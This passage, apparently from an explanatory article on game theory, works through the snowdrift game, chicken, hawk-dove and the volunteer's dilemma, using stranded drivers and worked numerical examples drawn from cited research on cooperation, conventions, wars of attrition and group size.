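Researchers have since found exceptions. In *The Co-evolution of Costly Signaling and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2026), players on a grid of 1,600 can send costly signals before they act, and contribution then rises in both the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma. Neighbours come to attach the same meaning to a signal, so they can recognize whom to contribute with. In *Heterogeneous fragmentation of empty sites promotes cooperation in phenotypically diverse populations* (2025), players instead carry visible tags and can contribute only to those with a matching tag. Either these selective contributors take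 over, withholders do, or the two types coexist.

### Contributions of any size

So far, each driver either digs or doesn't, but in practice a driver can also dig a little. In *The evolutionary origin of cooperators and defectors*, Doebeli, Hauert and Killingback (2004) studied a continuous snowdrift game, in which each player chooses how much to invest. If one player invests x and the other invests y, the first gets B(x + y) − C(x). The benefit B depends on their combined investment, and the cost C only on the player's own.

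Suppose everyone in a population invests the same amount, and someone occasionally appears who invests slightly more or less. Investment gradually rises if the benefit to an individual of investing slightly more exceeds the cost, and gradually falls if the benefit is smaller than the cost. Depending on the shapes of B and C, everyone may end up investing nothing or the maximum, or the population may settle at an intermediate level where the extra benefit equals the extra cost.

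A population that reaches such a level sometimes stays there and sometimes splits. In one of Doebeli and Hauert's simulations, a combined investment of s is worth 7s − 1.5s², and investing x costs 4.6x − x², with x between 0 and 1. Everyone ends up investing about 0.6. In another simulation, the benefit is 6s − 1.4s² and the cost is 4.56x − 1.6x². The population again moves to 0.6, but then splits into two groups that grow further apart, until some players invest 1 and the others nothing.

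When everyone else in the second population invests 0.6, a player gets 3.02 by doing the same, 3.10 by investing nothing and 3.06 by investing 1. Everyone has moved step by step to the level that gives the lowest payoff when the others invest 0.6. This happens because the cost curve flattens out faster than the benefit curve, so the first bit of work accounts for a disproportionate share of the cost. Similarly, if putting on boots and finding the shovel is half the effort of a job, it makes sense to do the whole job or not start.

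After the split, the two groups play an ordinary snowdrift game with payoffs T = 4.6, R = 3.44, S = 1.64 and P = 0. By the same calculation as for the drivers, about 59% of the players will invest fully. The average payoff is then 2.69, less than the 3.02 each player got when everyone invested 0.6.

Doebeli and colleagues named this the "tragedy of the commune". Contributions survive, unlike in Hardin's tragedy of the commons, but some members do nearly all the work. Hauert expects this to cause trouble among people, because unequal contributions offend common ideas of fairness. Once the mixture settles, the two groups have equal average payoffs, for the same reason as among the drivers. That probably wouldn't console the people doing the work, since they see who is working but not the averages.

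The model also explains why there should be distinct contributors and withholders at all, which the two-choice game does not. According to EvoLudo, the split happens even when players meet entirely at random.

### Playing again

Two drivers who meet at the same snowdrift every winter can sustain joint digging as an equilibrium. If they agree that when either one stays in the car, the other will never dig again, a driver who breaks the agreement then does best to dig alone every winter, for a payoff of 100. Breaking the agreement gains that driver 100 once and loses 100 in every later winter. There is no net gain if the drivers expect, on average, at least one more winter together, which means that after each winter the chance of another must be at least one half. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same b and c, breaking a similar agreement gains 200 once and loses 100 in every later round,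 so the players must expect at least two more rounds on average, which requires a chance of at least two-thirds.

The drivers can also take turns. Each then gets 300 one winter and 100 the next, an average of 200. Stark recommends turn-taking for games in which T + S is larger than 2R, because it gives the highest total payoff and splits it equally. The drivers who have to walk to a farm would get 100 each if both walked every time, so taking turns doubles their average payoff. Turn-taking is also more robust than joint digging, because the drivers are in one of the pure equilibria each winter, so neither gains by breaking the pattern, even in their last winter there.

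It is harder to say whether a population would discover such arrangements without anyone planning them. Doebeli and Hauert reported in 2005 that the few existing studies mostly found more contribution when players met repeatedly. One successful rule was "win-stay, lose-shift", which repeats a choice after a good result and changes it after a bad one. They also noted that a population can have a second stable state, in which everyone is a Retaliator and contributes, if it includes this type from Maynard Smith and Price's simulations, which is peaceful until provoked. But adding a type called Bully, which starts by withholding and gives in to anyone who does the same, creates another stable state, a mixture of Bullies and Hawks.

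Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, simulated repeated games among players who base each choice on the last one or two rounds, copy others who do better and occasionally try something new. In populations of 1,000 with frequent experimenting, players who remember two rounds reach the highest possible average payoff in the snowdrift game, the prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game. They learn to contribute together if 2R is larger than T + S, and to take turns if it is smaller. In populations of 100 with little experimenting, average payoffs stay low in many games.

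In Nowak's snowdrift games, players who remember only one round often fall into what Nowak calls the "Hold-trap". One player keeps contributing and the other keeps withholding for a long time, instead of swapping roles. The pair could still get the highest total by swapping occasionally in the right way, but players with slightly different rules can do better against them. Those rules spread and lower the average, and turn-takers can no longer establish themselves. The simulations suggest that the trap exists only when S is larger than R, so that contributing alone is better than contributing together. Doebeli and Hauert define the snowdrift game by the order T, R, S, P, which excludes this case, so one round of memory is enough for their game.

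Players who don't meet again can still know each other by reputation. Doebeli and Hauert described one model in which reputation increased contribution in this game and another in which it hindered it. Peña and colleagues have since tested 1,048,576 combinations of a rule for acting and a rule for judging others. When mistakes are very rare, only one rule for acting is stable in all the games they studied. Under this rule, a player in good standing contributes with partners in good standing and withholds from the rest, while a player in bad standing always contributes. For the rule to be stable, players must also judge each other by whether they follow it.

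Contributions from people in bad standing matter most in the snowdrift game. If two such people meet and each refuses to help the other because of that standing, both stay stuck. Someone who digs anyway may need an extra round to regain good standing, and gets S twice, while someone who refuses gets P and then R. In the snowdrift game, 2S can be larger than P + R. When it is, people who make amends do better than people who refuse, and their behaviour spreads.

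### Players who care about each other

All these models assume that players care only about their own payoff, but Salahshour and Couzin let players' preferences evolve. Each player has an altruism level between 0 and 1, which is the weight they put on the other player's payoff. The remaining weight goes on their own. Players choose whatever is best by this weighted sum, but their number of offspring depends on the actual payoffs, so altruism spreads only if it brings higher payoffs.

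In the snowdrift game, a population that starts out entirely selfish evolves until players are just altruistic enough to contribute no matter what the other does. The level of altruism required is (T − R)/(T − S), which is one half for the drivers. A driver who cares equally about both people is indifferent between helping to dig and staying in the car, since staying saves this driver 100 and costs the other 100. Less altruistic players do worse because they both withhold when they meet each other, and more altruistic players are easier for selfish ones to exploit. Putting the players on a grid makes little difference.

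The result depends on the strong assumption that each player can see exactly how altruistic the other is. Salahshour and Couzin argue that this is plausible in small groups or where people have reputations. The result also depends on what selfish players do when they meet. In the main version of the model, they play the mixed equilibrium and sometimes both withhold, and altruism spreads partly because it avoids this loss. If they can settle on a pure equilibrium instead, the population evolves into pairs in which one player contributes and the other withholds, rather than becoming unconditionally generous.

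## Is the snowdrift game the same as chicken, and who ends up contributing?

The snowdrift game, chicken and the hawk-dove game all rank the payoffs T > R > S > P. The hawk-dove game is closer to the snowdrift game than chicken is, because a single subtraction turns the snowdrift drivers' payoffs into the ones biologists use for fighting animals.

In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) describe two animals competing for a prize worth V. A Dove displays but retreats if the other attacks. A Hawk attacks and keeps going. Two Doves win equally often, so each averages V/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. Two Hawks fight until one is injured, which lowers its payoff by D, and the other takes the prize, so each averages (V − D)/2.

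Subtracting b − c from every payoff in the snowdrift game can't change anyone's best response, because it lowers the payoff from both of a player's options by the same amount.

| | Snowdrift | After subtracting b − c | Hawk-dove | With b = 300, c = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | b | c | V | 200 |
| R | b − c/2 | c/2 | V/2 | 100 |
| S | b − c | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P | 0 | c − b | (V − D)/2 | −100 |

The first three rows match if V = c. The last row then requires (c − D)/2 = c − b, so D = 2b − c. In effect, the drivers are fighting over who gets out of the work. The prize V is the 200 of digging that the winner avoids, and the injury D is the 400 that the pair would have gained by clearing the road.

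The equilibria match too. Maynard Smith and Parker show that the stable probability of playing Hawk is V/D, which is c/(2b − c). The probability of playing Dove is therefore 1 − c/(2b − c), the same as the share of contributors in the snowdrift game. If V is larger than D, every animal does best to fight. This happens when c > 2b − c, which simplifies to c > b, the same condition that turns the snowdrift game into a prisoner's dilemma.

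Chicken is a broader category than the snowdrift game, since it includes any four payoffs in the right order. In the snowdrift table, T + S always equals 2R. In Maynard Smith and Price's simulated fights between Hawks and Mice, T + S was 99.5 and 2R was 58, so the fights were games of chicken, but no values of b and c would produce those payoffs in the snowdrift game.

The chicken story also draws attention to threats and disaster, while the snowdrift story emphasizes work that benefits both players. A crash is sudden and final, whereas a driver who is still stuck after an hour can get out and dig. But in both games, each driver has the same reason to make the other give in.

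### Throwing away the shovel

Michael Taylor points out in *The Possibility of Cooperation* that each player in chicken gains by being the first to commit to withholding. Suppose each driver has one shovel, and one of them throws theirs into a ravine while the other watches. The driver who still has a shovel can dig alone for 100 or sit there for 0, and so digs. The driver without one gets 300. Announcing "I won't dig" is less effective, because the other driver knows that whoever says it would still want to dig if no one else did.

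But both drivers can do this. If both throw their shovels into the ravine, the road stays blocked and each gets 0. If only one does, that driver gets 300 and the other gets 100. If both keep their shovels, they play the ordinary game, which is worth 150 to each at the mixed equilibrium. The choice of whether to throw the shovel away is therefore also a game of chicken, played before the ordinary game.

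In the mixed equilibrium of this earlier game, each driver throws the shovel away 60% of the time. The road then stays blocked 40% of the time instead of 25%, and the average payoff falls from 150 to 120. A driver who can commit first benefits from being able to commit, but if neither can go first, the option makes both worse off.

People who meet repeatedly can try to commit by building a reputation for never digging. Ward (1987), in *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness*, argues that this strategy comes from two-player chicken and can backfire in larger groups. Suppose three drivers face a drift that takes two people to clear. One driver's digging makes the difference only if exactly one of the other two digs. If those two dig 40% and 30% of the time, the chance of that is 46%. If the more willing of them becomes known for never digging, the chance drops to 30%, so the first driver has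 less reason to dig. Ward warns that players who apply the two-player lesson to security or the environment may make those goods less likely to be provided.

### Making failure worse

Archetti (2009), in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict*, concludes that brinkmanship, or deliberately running a risk of disaster, can help a group, because a public good is more likely to be provided when its absence does more damage. In the volunteer's dilemma, one contributor is enough and each contributor bears the full burden. The two drivers who could walk to a farm for help face this dilemma. Each walks a third of the time at the mixed equilibrium, so nobody goes for help 44% of the time.

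Now suppose the drivers are so low on fuel that staying stuck would also do each of them 100 worth of harm. Waiting then pays 300 if the other driver walks and −100 if not. This averages 100, the same as walking, when the other driver walks half the time, so the chance that nobody goes falls from 44% to 25%. Each driver's average payoff stays at 100 despite the extra danger. At the snowdrift, where the drivers can share the work, the same danger would raise their average payoff from 150 to 167.

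The drivers gain from an emptier tank only if both adjust to the new mixed equilibrium. They gain nothing if one of them was certain to walk anyway, and they end up worse off if they each keep walking only a third of the time.

### Conventions and taking turns

Drivers can avoid the struggle if they can both see who should give way. In *Coordination*, Sugden (2005) describes two drivers approaching a crossroads. Each would rather keep going while the other slows down, but would slow down alone rather than have both keep up their speed. If both slow down, they still have to decide who goes first, and Sugden assumes this is worse for both than if only one had slowed down. This puts S above R, so the game isn't strictly chicken, but it has the same pair of pure equilibria. A rule that traffic on the minor road gives way selects one of them, and neither driver gains by breaking the rule if the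 other follows it.

The drivers at the snowdrift could agree that whoever is on the uphill side digs, even if the slope makes no difference to the work. Maynard Smith and Parker call this kind of difference an uncorrelated asymmetry, meaning that it affects neither the payoffs nor the players' ability to fight. In their example, one animal discovers something and another arrives later. The rule "Discoverers fight and latecomers retreat" is evolutionarily stable, and so is the opposite rule.

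The mixed equilibrium stops being stable once players can use such a rule. Suppose everyone digs half the time, whether they are uphill or downhill of the drift, and a few newcomers start digging only when they are uphill. Both players average 150 whenever at least one of them is a resident. When two newcomers meet, exactly one digs, so they average 200. The newcomers therefore do better overall, and their rule spreads. Once everyone follows it, anyone who goes back to digging at random averages 150 while the rest average 200.

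A coin toss would work just as well. If the loser digs, each driver averages 200, and neither has any reason to back out after the toss. This is called a correlated equilibrium, in which an outside signal assigns each player a role, and each does best to follow it as long as the others follow theirs. *Strict and Symmetric Correlated Equilibria Are the Distributions of the ESS's* proves that in a standard model of animal conflicts, the stable role conventions are exactly the correlated equilibria that treat both players alike and leave each strictly worse off for deviating.

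A convention can last even if it is unfair. A driver who lives on the uphill side and digs every winter gets 100 by following the rule and 0 by refusing, provided that the downhill driver really would stay in the car. Parker and Rubenstein stress this condition in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. They found that a rule such as "fight in one role, retreat in the other" is stable only if the fight that animals hold in reserve would do enough damage, even though that fight never happens while the rule works. If the downhill driver would start digging after five minutes, the uphill driver could break the rule and lose only five minutes.

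Taking turns is also a convention, but it relies on who dug last time, so strangers can't use it as they can the slope of the road. It is less attractive when one person finds the job much easier. If digging costs one driver 60 and the other 240, taking turns costs an average of 150 a winter, compared with 60 if the first driver always digs.

### When one player finds the job easier

Suppose the drivers have to walk to the farm again, and getting home is still worth 300 to each. The walk costs 60 for one driver, who has snowshoes, and 240 for the other, who has a bad knee. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, shows that in the mixed equilibrium the driver with the bad knee is more likely to go, although most people would expect the driver with the snowshoes to do it.

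Let q be the probability that the driver with the bad knee waits. The driver with snowshoes gets 240 by walking and an average of 300(1 − q) by waiting. These are equal when q is 60/300, or 0.2. By the same reasoning, the driver with the bad knee is indifferent when the one with snowshoes waits with probability 240/300, or 0.8. So the driver with the bad knee walks 80% of the time and the one with snowshoes only 20%. In general, for players 1 and 2,

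q₁ = c₂/b₂ and q₂ = c₁/b₁,

where q₁ is the probability that player 1 withholds. Each player's behaviour depends on the other player's cost and benefit. The driver with snowshoes has so much to gain from walking that only a partner who nearly always walks can make waiting equally attractive. The result also holds for digging, where two contributors split the work.

Diekmann calls this "a very paradoxical result". In one of his examples, a firm undercuts the rest of a price cartel and another firm has to punish it. The firm that could punish most cheaply is the least likely to do so. In another, three bystanders watch someone drown, and the only one who can swim is the least likely to jump in. With three or more players, this kind of equilibrium exists only if they aren't too unequal. But people generally volunteered less when it cost them more, both in Diekmann's own two-player experiments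 and in those Healy and Pate report in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*.

The pure equilibria include the sensible outcome, in which the driver with snowshoes always walks and gets 240, while the driver with the bad knee waits and gets 300. Mancur Olson described this pattern in 1965 as the "exploitation of the great by the small".

"Exploitation" is a slightly odd word for what happens to the driver with snowshoes, who gets 240 by going in the pure equilibrium and also averages 240 in the mixed one. The driver with the bad knee averages only 60 in the mixed equilibrium but gets 300 in the pure one. The driver with snowshoes could do better only in the other pure equilibrium, where the driver with the bad knee goes.

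There are good reasons to expect the sensible pure equilibrium. Diekmann cites Thomas Schelling's idea that people settle on whichever solution stands out, which here is that the driver with snowshoes walks. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's formal theory for choosing among equilibria selects the same one. To see why, suppose each driver treats the other's choice as a coin toss. Waiting is then worth 150 on average to either driver. Walking is worth 240 to the driver with snowshoes and 60 to the other, so the first walks and the second waits.

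In evolutionary models, the player with the lowest cost doesn't always volunteer. Myatt and Wallace, in *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, let players revise their choices over time, usually but not always for the better. In the long run, the volunteer may be someone with a relatively high cost whose behaviour is more stable. He, Wang and Li (2014), in *Evolutionary stability in the asymmetric volunteer's dilemma*, defend the paradox that strong players withhold more often than weak ones. But that seems unlikely when everyone can see who is strong, because "strong" and "weak" are then roles, like "uphill" and "downhill", and a mixed equilibrium between two such roles isn't stable.

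### Waiting for someone else to give in

So far each driver has made only one decision, but in practice a driver can keep waiting to see whether the other gets out. Game theorists call this a war of attrition, a contest won by whoever holds out longer. It began as a model of animal conflict. Economists now also use it to study lobbying and industries in which some firms have to close (Levin, 2004, *Wars of Attrition*).

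Suppose each driver loses 1 for every minute in the car, and whoever gives in loses 200 by clearing the road alone. Waiting another minute is worthwhile only if the other driver has at least a 1 in 200 chance of giving in during that minute. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver therefore gives in with a chance of 1 in 200 per minute, and the road stays blocked for 100 minutes on average. Each driver loses an average of 100 by waiting and another 100 by digging, since each digs half the time. That leaves each with 100, the same as if they had dug alone at the start, because the loss from waiting cancels the gain from the chance that the other driver digs.

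Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, studied people who have different costs of contributing and know only their own. As Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) explain in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing*, there is an equilibrium in which people with higher costs wait longer, so the person with the lowest cost contributes first. Waiting an extra minute is worth more to someone with a high cost, because someone else may contribute in that time and spare them the larger cost.

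To see how long they wait, suppose each driver's cost could be anything from 0 to 200 with equal probability. Let t(x) be how long a driver with cost x waits. If the other driver hasn't moved by then, the other's cost must be between x and 200. Holding out as long as someone whose cost is one unit higher would save x with a probability of about 1/(200 − x), so it is worth about x/(200 − x) more minutes. Adding up these minutes from 0 to x gives

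t(x) = 200 ln(200/(200 − x)) − x.

A driver with a cost of 50 waits up to 8 minutes, one with a cost of 100 up to 39, and one with a cost of 150 up to 127.

The driver with the lower cost of digging always digs, but only after a delay. That cost averages 67, and the wait averages 33 minutes. Because both drivers wait, the delay adds another 67, bringing the average total to 133. If they had tossed a coin at the start, they would often have picked the driver with the higher cost, but the total would have averaged only 100.

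Waiting does better than a coin toss when a few people have very high costs. Suppose nine drivers in ten can dig at a cost of 10 and the tenth at a cost of 290. A pair's average total cost would then be 38 with a coin toss and about 26 with the waiting game, because a short delay is worth it to avoid sending out the driver with the higher cost. But Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, found that the waiting game generally also has a continuum of equilibria in which the two players follow different rules, so the person who gives in first needn't be the one with the lower cost.

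The delay can disappear if everyone knows everyone else's costs. Bilodeau and Slivinski consider jobs such as cleaning a shared toilet, quieting a baby at night and chairing a university department. With no deadline, there is an equilibrium for each person in which that person volunteers immediately and nobody else ever does. A deadline almost always leaves only one outcome.

Suppose a snowplough will arrive after 300 minutes, and the drivers are again the one with snowshoes, who finds the walk as bad as waiting 60 minutes, and the one with the bad knee, who finds it as bad as waiting 240. After the first hour, help would save less than 240 minutes, so the driver with the bad knee will never set out. The driver with snowshoes will then have no reason to wait any longer and will go. The driver with the bad knee can predict this, and would rather wait up to an hour than make the walk. The driver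 with snowshoes can predict that too, and so will set out immediately.

In Bilodeau and Slivinski's model, the outcome is the same however far away the deadline is. Other things being equal, the volunteer is the person with the highest benefit relative to cost, the most impatient person, or the one who will enjoy the result for longest. A professor close to retirement is therefore less likely to volunteer as chair than a younger colleague. Even if people care how the chair does the job, the same person volunteers as long as everyone would still rather leave the job to somebody else.

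*Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance* (Morath, 2011) shows that people don't always benefit from finding out their own costs, even if it helps to know other people's. In the model, two people can each learn how much work a job would be for them, and each can see whether the other has checked, but not what the other learned. If neither volunteers before a deadline, one of them is chosen at random to do the job.

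Suppose the job costs 60 or 240 with equal probability, and the deadline is 50 minutes away. Someone who hasn't checked the cost expects it to be 150. Waiting for the random choice has an expected cost of 50 plus half of 150, or 125, so this person waits. Someone who has checked and found a cost of 60 volunteers at once, because waiting has an expected cost of 80. Not checking is therefore a way to commit to waiting, much like throwing away the shovel. With a deadline this short, there are equilibria in which one person checks and the other deliberately doesn't, but with a long enough deadline both do better by checking.

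## What happens when many people could contribute?

The question of who contributes gets harder when a line of cars is waiting behind the snowdrift. Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) describes the simplest game of this kind, which has N players. As with the two drivers who could walk to a farm for help, one contributor is enough to give everyone the benefit b, and each contributor bears the full cost c.

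Suppose getting home is worth 300 to each driver, and walking reduces a driver's payoff by 60. A driver does best to walk if nobody else will (240 instead of 0) and to stay in the car if somebody else will (300 instead of 240), so neither choice is dominant, however many drivers there are.

*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* illustrates the game with prisoners. All of them will serve ten years unless at least one confesses. Anyone who confesses serves one year, and the rest go free. Despite the prisoners, this isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a prisoner is better off confessing only if nobody else does.

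### The mixed equilibrium

Suppose each driver stays in the car with probability q. A driver who walks gets b − c for certain. A driver who stays gets b unless all N − 1 others stay too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so staying is worth b(1 − q^(N−1)) on average. The two are equal when

q^(N−1) = c/b.

Each driver therefore walks with probability 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody walks is q^N, or (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). With a cost of 60 and a benefit of 300, c/b is 0.2:

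| Number of drivers | Chance that a given driver walks | Average number who walk | Chance that nobody walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 1.60 | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 1.66 | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 1.64 | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 1.61 | 20% |

A hundred drivers are five times as likely as two to be left without help, although any of the hundred could fetch it. Each person does less in a larger group and, surprisingly, the extra people don't make up for that.

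This follows from the equation above. A driver is willing to leave the choice to chance only if the probability that all the others stay is exactly 20%, because the expected loss from staying, 20% of 300, then equals the 60 that walking costs. This 20% is the same for any group size, but the whole group fails only if this driver stays too. In a pair, each driver stays 20% of the time, so both stay 4% of the time. Among a hundred drivers, each stays 98% of the time, so the chance that all of them stay is almost 20%. As the group grows, this chance approaches c/b.

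The average payoff doesn't depend on the size of the group either. A driver who walks gets 240 whatever the others do, and staying must be equally good, so everyone averages b − c, the same as a driver alone on the road.

Diekmann pointed out that players can guarantee themselves this payoff by always contributing. *Cost Sharing in a Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie and Franzen, 1998) states that John Harsanyi's theory therefore recommends that everyone volunteer with certainty. If ten drivers follow this advice, they incur a total cost of 600 for a job that costs 60, and each would have done better by staying in the car while the others worked.

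### Ten willing people and no volunteer

The game also has N pure equilibria, in each of which a different person is the only contributor. Help is then certain, and nobody makes an unnecessary trip. With ten drivers, the total payoff is 2,940, compared with 2,400 in the mixed equilibrium. About 500 of the 540 difference comes from the times when nobody walks, and the rest from the times when several do.

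All ten drivers are willing to walk if necessary, but they have no way to settle on one of them. As in the two-player game, the driver who goes does worse than the rest, getting 240 while the other nine get 300. But 240 is also what each driver averages in the mixed equilibrium, so picking somebody arbitrarily, such as the driver at the front of the line, leaves nobody worse off than if each had decided independently. If they draw lots and the loser goes, each averages 294.

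Each driver would still prefer a rule that picks somebody else. The rule also has to pick exactly one person. "The uphill driver walks" works for two cars on a slope, but "drivers with good boots walk" may send six people to the farm or none. Diekmann concluded that game theory gives a definite answer to the dilemma only if the players can talk freely beforehand.

He also considered a solution for people who can't talk to each other, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. If all the drivers reason alike, they will choose the same probability, so each should choose the one that is best when everyone uses it. The average payoff is b(1 − q^N) − c(1 − q), which is highest when q^(N−1) = c/(Nb). Ten drivers would each walk 35% of the time, help would fail to come only 1.3% of the time, and each would average 275. Diekmann objected that this isn't an equilibrium, because a driver who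 stays in the car while the other nine behave this way averages 294.

Relatives may come closer to this outcome. The biological model in *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* gives each other group member's payoff a weight r, the degree of relatedness, and the equilibrium becomes

q^(N−1) = c/(b(1 + r(N − 1))).

With r = 1, this is the superrational solution. With r = 1/2, as for full siblings, the chance that nobody contributes is 1.8% in a pair, 3.4% in a group of five, 2.5% in a group of ten and 0.4% in a group of a hundred. As the group grows, failure at first becomes more likely, as it does among unrelated drivers. But each contribution also helps more siblings, and eventually this outweighs the temptation to leave the job to someone else. *The volunteer's dilemma and the optimal size of a social group* (2009) argues that success can be most likely at an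 intermediate size. This can happen among relatives if a failure also does less damage to each member of a larger group.

### Splitting the cost

Weesie and Franzen observe that the full-cost assumption suits some jobs better than others. Five witnesses who all phone the police about a crime each make a whole phone call, whereas five people who paint a community centre together each paint a fifth of it. Clearing a snowdrift can be shared in the same way as the painting, so the many-player snowdrift game lets contributors divide the cost.

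Souza, Pacheco and Santos (2009), in *Evolution of cooperation under N-person snowdrift games*, place N drivers at a blocked crossroads. If k of them dig, each digger gets b − c/k and everyone else gets b. Suppose a share x of the population digs. One more digger makes a difference only if none of the other N − 1 drivers in the group digs, so the average gain from digging is b(1 − x)^(N−1). A digger's share of the cost averages c(1 − (1 − x)^N)/(Nx). In equilibrium the two are equal:

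b(1 − x)^(N−1) = c(1 − (1 − x)^N)/(Nx).

For two drivers, this gives the familiar 1 − c/(2b − c). For larger groups it usually has to be solved numerically. The table compares the two cost rules, with b = 300 and c = 60:

| Number of drivers | Nobody contributes, full cost each | Nobody contributes, cost split | Average payoff, full cost each | Average payoff, cost split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 1% | 240 | 267 |
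| 5 | 13% | 4% | 240 | 275 |
| 10 | 17% | 6% | 240 | 277 |
| 100 | 20% | 7% | 240 | 279 |

Splitting the work makes people more willing to contribute, but Weesie and Franzen prove that the chance of success still falls as the group grows, towards a limit below 100%. Few people contribute even in a large group, so a digger usually still has a substantial share of the work. At these values, the average number of diggers approaches 2.7 as the group grows.

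Average payoffs nevertheless rise slightly with group size, so a larger group can fail more often even though its members are better off on average. Judging a group only by how often it succeeds is therefore risky.

The drivers who volunteer could also draw lots, with the loser doing all the work. The average cost is the same, so this changes nothing for people who care only about averages, but people who dislike risk volunteer less under the lottery. Weesie and Franzen add that everyone would prefer a lottery that includes the whole group. For ten drivers, that would raise the average payoff from 277 to 294, because somebody would always dig.

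As in the two-player game, the mixture of diggers and non-diggers is stable when groups form at random in a very large population. Souza and colleagues found that digging disappears in small populations if nearly everyone is in the same group. A digger then helps almost all of its rivals while doing work that those who stay in their cars avoid, and evolution favors those who do better than others. In *Collective Evolutionary Dynamics and Spatial Reciprocity under the N-Person Snowdrift Game*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2012) placed players on a regular network in groups of five. Compared with random groups, the network increased contributions when c was below about 30% of b and reduced them above that, much as the grid does for pairs.

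### When extra help makes the whole job cheaper

If diggers split the work equally, the total cost is 60 whether one person digs or ten do. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, assume instead that the total falls as more people join. They set the benefit to 1 and give each of k contributors a cost of c^k. With c = 0.2 and the benefit scaled up to 300, a lone digger bears a cost of 60, two diggers bear 12 each (24 in total) and three bear 2.4 each (about 7 in total).

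This assumption can make the mixed equilibrium better than the pure ones, as the case of two drivers shows:

| Cost rule | Cost to each if both dig | Average payoff, mixed equilibrium | Average payoff, one digger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cost each | 60 | 240 | 270 |
| Cost split equally | 30 | 267 | 270 |
| Total cost falls | 12 | 286 | 270 |

Under the first two rules, a second digger never lowers the total cost, so no outcome is better than having one driver dig. Under the third, the best outcome is for both to dig, which gives each of them 288. This isn't an equilibrium, because either would save 12 by staying in the car. But in the mixed equilibrium each digs 95% of the time, so both usually dig, which never happens in a pure equilibrium. For two drivers, the mixed equilibrium has a higher average payoff than a pure one as long as c is less than about 38% of b.

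The effect of group size can reverse as well. With c = 0.2, the chance that nobody digs rises slightly from 0.23% with two drivers to 0.27% with three, then falls to 0.11% with ten and 0.04% with a hundred. But if the cost of digging alone is half the benefit, failure becomes more common as the group grows, rising from 11% in a pair towards 25%. Even when the cost is low, a single digger gives the better average once there are about 600 drivers, because a failure then hurts so many people that even a tiny risk of it outweighs one person's 60.

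Amir and colleagues suggest that the model fits naval patrols against pirates, where each country can guard the waters nearest to it, and whistleblowing, where retaliation gets harder as more people come forward. In both cases the total burden could plausibly fall as more contribute, but the formula makes it fall extremely fast. The formula also uses the same number to set how hard the job is for one person and how much help lightens it, so a job that is easy for one person automatically gets dramatically easier with help. There is no obvious reason why the two should be linked.

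### Jobs that need several people

Now suppose a fallen tree blocks the road, and it takes two people to lift it. Anyone who tries loses 60, whether or not enough others join in. A driver who expects nobody else to get out should stay in the car, since they would lose 60 and achieve nothing. Nobody contributing is therefore an equilibrium, as in the assurance game. But a driver who expects two others to lift should also stay in the car, as in the snowdrift game.

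*Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods* (Palfrey and Rosenthal, 1984) analyses games in which the good requires at least k contributors. In one pure equilibrium, exactly k people contribute, so no effort is wasted and none of them can drop out without losing the good. A person's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly k − 1 of the others contribute, and in a mixed equilibrium the probability of that must equal c/b.

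For four drivers and a tree that takes two to lift, the condition is 3p(1 − p)² = 0.2, where p is the probability that each driver lifts. It has two solutions, an unstable one at about 8% and a stable one at about 69%. If fewer than 8% of a population are lifters, they rarely find a partner and die out. If the share is between 8% and 69%, lifters do better than non-lifters, and their share grows until it reaches 69%. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) concentrates on the higher solution, as Archetti and Scheuring and others had done in evolutionary models. Besides being stable, this solution gives everyone the highest payoff of any equilibrium in which all players use the same probability.

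Even this equilibrium gets worse as the group grows. Four drivers move the tree 91% of the time, with an average payoff of 231. With ten drivers, these figures fall to 79% and 222, and in very large groups they approach 72% and 216. Nöldeke and Peña prove that the chance of success and the average payoff always fall with group size when the job needs more than one person but not the whole group. They see this as confirming Mancur Olson's claim that "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The original volunteer's dilemma only partly supports this claim, because success becomes less likely as the group grows but the average payoff stays the same.

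Adding one more person can also end contribution entirely. Suppose the tree takes six people to lift. With 22 drivers, in the best mixed equilibrium, they move it a little under half the time. With 23, this equilibrium no longer exists because, whatever the probability that each driver gets out, the chance that exactly five of the other 22 do so is below 20%, too low to justify paying 60. Unless the drivers can assign roles, the only equilibrium left is for everyone to stay in the car.

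If people get a refund whenever too few others contribute, a mixed equilibrium with some contributions exists for any group size. Palfrey and Rosenthal also show that each mixed equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more people contribute on average. Refunds are possible for money but not for time spent pushing at a tree.

*Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* reports that failure is most likely when a job needs an intermediate number of people. In the best mixed equilibrium for ten drivers, the tree stays put 17% of the time if it takes one person to move it, 24% if it takes four, and only 3% if it takes nine. When a job needs nearly everyone, each person can see that staying in the car will probably make it fail. But that level of cooperation is hard to reach, because joining is worthwhile only once almost everyone else is contributing.

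Souza and colleagues found both effects in a version where contributors split the cost. Their examples are an Amish community building a church and neighbours stacking sandbags before a flood. As the required number of contributors rises, each contributor's maximum share of the cost falls, and the stable fraction of contributors grows. But the fraction needed to get started also grows, and a population that starts below it ends up with no contributors.

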